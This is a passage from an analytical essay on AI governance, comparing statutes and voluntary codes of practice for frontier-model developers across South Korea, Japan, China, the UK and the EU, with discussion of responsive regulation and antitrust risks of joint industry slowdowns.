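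**South Korea** has the law most like the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California. Large foreign companies must name a representative in the country. The government writes the detailed rules itself, so there is no code for companies to sign or refuse. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

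**Japan** passed a law in 2025 that has no penalties. Under it, the government expects companies to cooperate with its AI policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. A company that ignores the advice may lose goodwill, which can matter in Japan.

**China** is the strictest of the four, though mainly about content. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. A 2024 technical document sets exact targets for the assessment, which a developer cannot meet with a vague safety plan. For example, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. But most of the tests are for political,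 discriminatory or otherwise prohibited content, and a model could pass them and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt models not offered to the public in China.

**The UK** has no statute for developers of frontier models. Ministers rely on the AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its testers have more technical expertise than most regulators and have examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

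## When is a statute better, and when a code?

A statute works better for a duty that firms already know how to meet and outsiders can check. A code works better for developing methods that are still changing, but only if a law also binds the firms that do not sign. Several of the usual arguments for one form also apply to the other.

### The arguments for a code

A code lets developers' staff help write the rules, and developers know far more about their models than governments do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. The best technique can differ from one model to the next, so a developer's own staff are usually better at it than an official with a checklist.

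But the people who know most about a model's dangers work for the company that loses money if the launch is delayed. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to consult them, and an equally good reason to give officials access to models and money to hire testers. It does not justify letting a firm ignore the test results.

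Safety methods also change faster than legislation. In 2024 much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on training with human ratings, but newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A statute that required the older method could have held back the newer one. A code should be easier to update, yet the EU's code has not changed since July 2025, and its first review may not come until mid-2027. Parliament and the Council, by contrast, amended the AI Act itself in eight months.

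Another argument is that firms follow rules more willingly when they have had a say in them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's fieldwork in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Managers quite often did costly things because the law required it, even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. They resented inspectors who treated them as cheats, and one nursing home administrator complained that an agency's nurses "always assume the worst".

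This is better evidence for courteous inspectors than for negotiated rules, because the managers were obeying ordinary law. It also gives little reassurance about firms that refuse to sign. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5 percent was credible. If AI developers are at all similar, letting a firm that refuses to sign cut corners could also make the signatories less likely to comply.

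Finally, letting firms choose their method can save money. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers must stop their models from helping anyone grow a pathogen. One runs its model on its own computers and can either block bad answers for €2 million a year or clean its training data for €6 million. The other publishes its weights, so blocking is useless, and cleaning its data costs €5 million. A rule that requires both firms to clean their data would cost them €11 million in total, while a rule that sets only the result would cost them €7 million.

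A statute can require a result just as well as a code can, and let firms choose the cheapest way to achieve it. In either case, the saving is worth having only if someone can measure the result, because otherwise a firm's cheapest option is to do less.

### The arguments for a statute

A firm that refuses a code can avoid costs that its competitors bear. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A statute reduces that pressure by putting the same duty on every firm.

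The same duty can still burden some firms far more than others. A compliance programme that costs €5 million a year is trivial for Meta but ruinous for a company with €20 million in turnover. The American states therefore apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which brings back some of the unequal treatment.

Statutes also have more democratic authority. Elected politicians voted for the AI Act, whereas nobody held a formal vote on the Code, and no single body controlled its drafting, signing and approval. But the Act's requirement to "assess and mitigate" risk doesn't settle the important question of how much risk to accept. The Act leaves that first to each provider and then to the AI Office. Legislators would have a stronger claim to democratic authority if they decided this themselves and left experts to work out how to measure the risk.

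Courts can settle what a statute means, and other firms can then rely on the answer. A dispute over the word "appropriate" in the Code may never reach a judge, because breaking the Code is not in itself illegal. But court rulings on a statute take years, and no court has yet interpreted Article 55.

Codes are also more exposed to capture, which happens when a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises. Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU law governs how officials develop a code of practice, whereas a 2012 regulation sets rules for developing standards. Experts in the EU Code's working groups complained that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft.

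Industry can weaken statutes too, as it did in California and New York, but legislators at least have to vote for the weaker text. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that the friendly relations that make cooperation possible also make capture and corruption easier. They propose giving public-interest groups a formal part in supervision, a remedy that would suit either a statute or a code.

The best argument for a statute is that it outlasts the managers who accepted it. Any signatory can leave the AI Code when its owners or its market change. Enforcement of a statute can also collapse, but it can recover. Enforcement of the American Clean Water Act fell to 27 percent of its 1977 peak by 1982, early in the Reagan administration. After a public backlash, it rose to 30 percent above that peak by 1984. Officials could restore enforcement without a new law or the companies' consent because the duties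 had stayed in force.

### Persuasion with penalties behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators should neither trust every firm nor punish every lapse. A firm that cares only about money will exploit a trusting regulator, and a firm that wants to behave well will turn hostile under a punitive one. Many managers have both motives, and the regulator cannot tell in advance which one they will act on.

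Their solution is tit for tat, a strategy the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator starts by cooperating, gets tough when the firm cheats, and forgives it once it complies again.

Some invented figures show why this can work even on a firm that cares only about profit. The developer's profit from each release depends on what it does and how the regulator treats it:

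| | Friendly regulator | Tough regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | €3 million | €0 |
| Firm cheats | €5 million | €1 million |

Suppose the regulator is tough on the release that follows any cheating. A firm that always complies earns €3 million per release. If it cheats every other time, it earns €5 million and then nothing, an average of €2.5 million. If it always cheats, it earns €5 million once and €1 million on each later release. Complying earns the most over many releases, but a firm that plans only one release earns more by cheating. Tit for tat therefore does little to deter a small developer that publishes one open model and disappears.

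The regulator also needs penalties of different severity. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange them in a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, a suspended licence and, at the top, a permanent ban. Most cases should end at the bottom. Firms know that a regulator whose only penalty is a ban cannot use it for a minor offence.

The EU has a fairly complete set of escalating enforcement steps for AI models, from informal talks to withdrawal from the market. The weak point is delay, because a firm gains from every month of informal talks if waiting has no consequences. The AI Office could address this by stating in each letter to a firm when it will take the next step.

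#### What this means for a firm that refuses

The Act allows firms to comply by means other than the Code, so refusing to sign is not cheating. On this theory, the AI Office should approach Meta as politely as it would a signatory and leave it alone if its evidence is good. If Meta gives evasive answers, the Office should move up the pyramid, then come back down once Meta fixes the problem. The theory predicts that most refusers would meet their legal duties without signing, but that a refuser will stall if it believes the Office will never go beyond the first letter.

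Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency that rarely uses its great powers is vulnerable to a legal defeat when it finally tries to. The Commission would therefore be wise to begin with a violation that is easy to prove, such as a missing training-data summary, before it argues in court about how to test for pathogens.

Braithwaite's later work on *responsive regulation*, described on his website, adds that regulators should support the best firms as well as punish the worst. Industry leaders raise the standard and then pull the others up to it. The AI Act's state-of-the-art requirement could have this effect, since a firm that does not sign will find it harder to rely on its own staff for testing once signatories make outside testing normal.

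The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. One was the central bank, which could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. Regulators who have tried gradual escalation have often found it hard to do.

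### Bargaining in the shadow of a law

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for a government's threat to impose rules if an industry does not regulate itself. How much a firm will agree to depends largely on how likely the law is. The firm in the earlier pollution example would accept an agreement costing up to €8 million if the chance of a law were 50 percent, but only €1.6 million if it were 10 percent. We would therefore expect firms to refuse a code that has no statute behind it, or drop parts of it, when political support for legislation falls.

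In the EU the law already exists, so the remaining threats are enforcement and the common rules that the Commission could write to replace the Code. Those rules would also bind signatories, which might give them a reason to press non-signatories to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite note that industry associations sometimes discipline members whose conduct could bring stricter regulation on everyone. But Meta's refusal to sign cannot by itself trigger the common rules, so the other companies have little reason to fear it.

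A threat can also backfire by turning a technical discussion into a political contest that the industry expects to win. Meyer (2012), in *Political contestation in the shadow of hierarchy*, studied efforts to standardise European intermodal transport, in which goods travel by a mix of ship, rail and road. The industry could regulate itself without a threat. When the Commission threatened tighter rules, the industry's effort failed, and the political fight that followed ended with looser rules.

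That is a real danger for AI, because American companies can easily appeal to Washington. The rest of Meyer's finding applies less well to AI. Transport companies benefit directly when their equipment fits together, so they have their own reasons to agree on a standard. An AI developer gains much less from a limit that delays its product.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues suggest that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of the most advanced systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. As good practice emerged, specific rules would gradually replace most of the principles.

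How specific the rules should be at first would differ by duty. Rules on what developers report could be specific from the start, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have commercial reasons to disclose little. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities or audit training data should stay general for now, and rules on security against theft should fall somewhere in between. The EU Code follows much the same pattern, with exact requirements for documents and looser ones for testing.

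The proposal rests on seven assumptions. It assumes that risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are young, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise, that they can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can live with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

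Two of these assumptions look doubtful in the EU. Judging a company's own methods may be easier than writing rules, but it still takes experts, and the AI Office has few. The assumption about uncertainty made sense when a handful of very rich companies built frontier models. But the Code's chairs expect hundreds of models to cross the EU's threshold within a few years, and a start-up cannot afford lawyers to work out what "acceptable" means.

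*Regulating AI Agents* objects that wide discretion for providers can weaken the limits on what they build, and that objection applies here too. The proposal relies on close supervision to prevent this, so its success depends on the quality of the regulator.

It also sets no condition for moving from principles to rules, so a company that likes vague principles can always say that practice has not settled. Industries do not always move from principles to rules either. American nuclear regulation began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started with more expertise than the industry.

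### When competitors agree to be careful

Developers could also agree on safety limits among themselves, but competition law forbids rivals from making many kinds of agreements that restrict what they offer customers.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they want to represent paid subscribers across the country. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable.

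The plaintiffs object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives saying similar things in public may not amount to one. If they prove one, good intentions will not be a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to prevent unsafe work. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so a common test of models' hacking skills would be easier to defend than a joint promise to release weaker models.

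Competition law can also protect the public from companies that agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI developers could likewise keep them from testing more than the minimum.

#### A waiver, or guidance?

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

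A waiver for safety talks could also protect talks about prices or launch dates. Regulators could avoid that risk by instead issuing guidance on which discussions they consider harmless, but this would do little about this lawsuit, because guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the judge who hears their case.

#### How a public code differs

The EU Code carries much less of this risk. A public authority organised it, independent experts wrote it, and anyone can read it. Each provider signs separately and sets its own level of acceptable risk, so it makes no promise to its rivals about when to release a model. A firm that dislikes the terms can stay in the market and comply in another way.

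None of this gives signatories immunity. If they used the AI Office's taskforce meetings to arrange a joint pause, they could face much the same accusation as the four American companies. A limit that each developer would accept only if its rivals did too is therefore a good candidate for a statute, because companies bound by the same legal limit do not need to agree on it with one another.

### A test for legislators

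A legislator can choose the form for each duty by asking five questions:

- **How severe is the harm?** If one careless firm could cause a disaster, the duty has to bind every firm that could cause it.
- **How settled are the methods?** Settled methods can go into the statute or a binding regulation. Unsettled ones belong in a code or in guidance that officials can revise.
- **How many firms are there?** A regulator can examine ten firms' own methods, but it needs simple common rules for hundreds.
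- **Can anyone observe the conduct?** If outsiders cannot see a breach, the law has to give the regulator access to records and models.
- **Is there a credible sanction?** Without one, even a statute may not move a firm that refuses to comply.

Severity matters most in deciding whether to have a binding duty at all. The state of the methods determines where to put the detail. The results for three duties in the EU are quite different:

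| | Training-data summary | Incident reports | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Moderate, mainly to copyright holders | High, because a failure may recur | Possibly catastrophic |
| Methods | Settled | Mostly settled, except for what counts as an incident | Unsettled |
| Firms | Dozens or more | About 5 to 15 for now | About 5 to 15 for now |
| Visible to outsiders | Yes | Only if someone discloses the incident | Only with access to the model |
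| Credible sanction | Yes | Yes, if the definition is clear | Doubtful until the regulator can judge the tests |
| **Best form** | **Statute with an official template** | **Statute with a definition and deadline** | **Statutory duty and access, with methods in a code** |

A code adds almost nothing to the AI Office's compulsory template for the training-data summary. An official can tell within minutes that a summary is missing, and a small developer can fill in the template without negotiating over it.

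**Incident reports** need a statute because firms have the most reason to keep quiet about the worst incidents. The definition of an incident should cover a model that breaks into someone else's systems, even if nobody is hurt. California's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the EU's may not either. The law could require a short notice within 72 hours and a full report some weeks later, and let the regulator revise the form. Penalties should be much higher for failing to report than for an honest but incomplete report, or firms will prefer not to look for incidents.

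**Evaluating dangerous capabilities** calls for both a statute and a code. The statute should require tests before release, a record of who carried them out, and access for the regulator's own testers. It could also require at least one evaluator who does not answer to the people in charge of the launch. The code should describe the tests, since today's best test may be useless next year. A firm that does not sign the code could use other tests, but it would have to show why they are good enough.

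Legislators could also supply the missing trigger for turning a code's methods into binding rules. For example, once most signatories had used the same test for two years, the regulator would have to make it binding or publish its reasons for not doing so. Binding tests would eventually cover firms that never signed, without fixing methods in law too early.

The best form for these tests could change as the market grows. If 200 models crossed the threshold, each of the AI Office's 38 safety staff would have about five to assess. A crude test that applied to everyone might then protect the public better than 200 individual explanations that the staff had no time to read.
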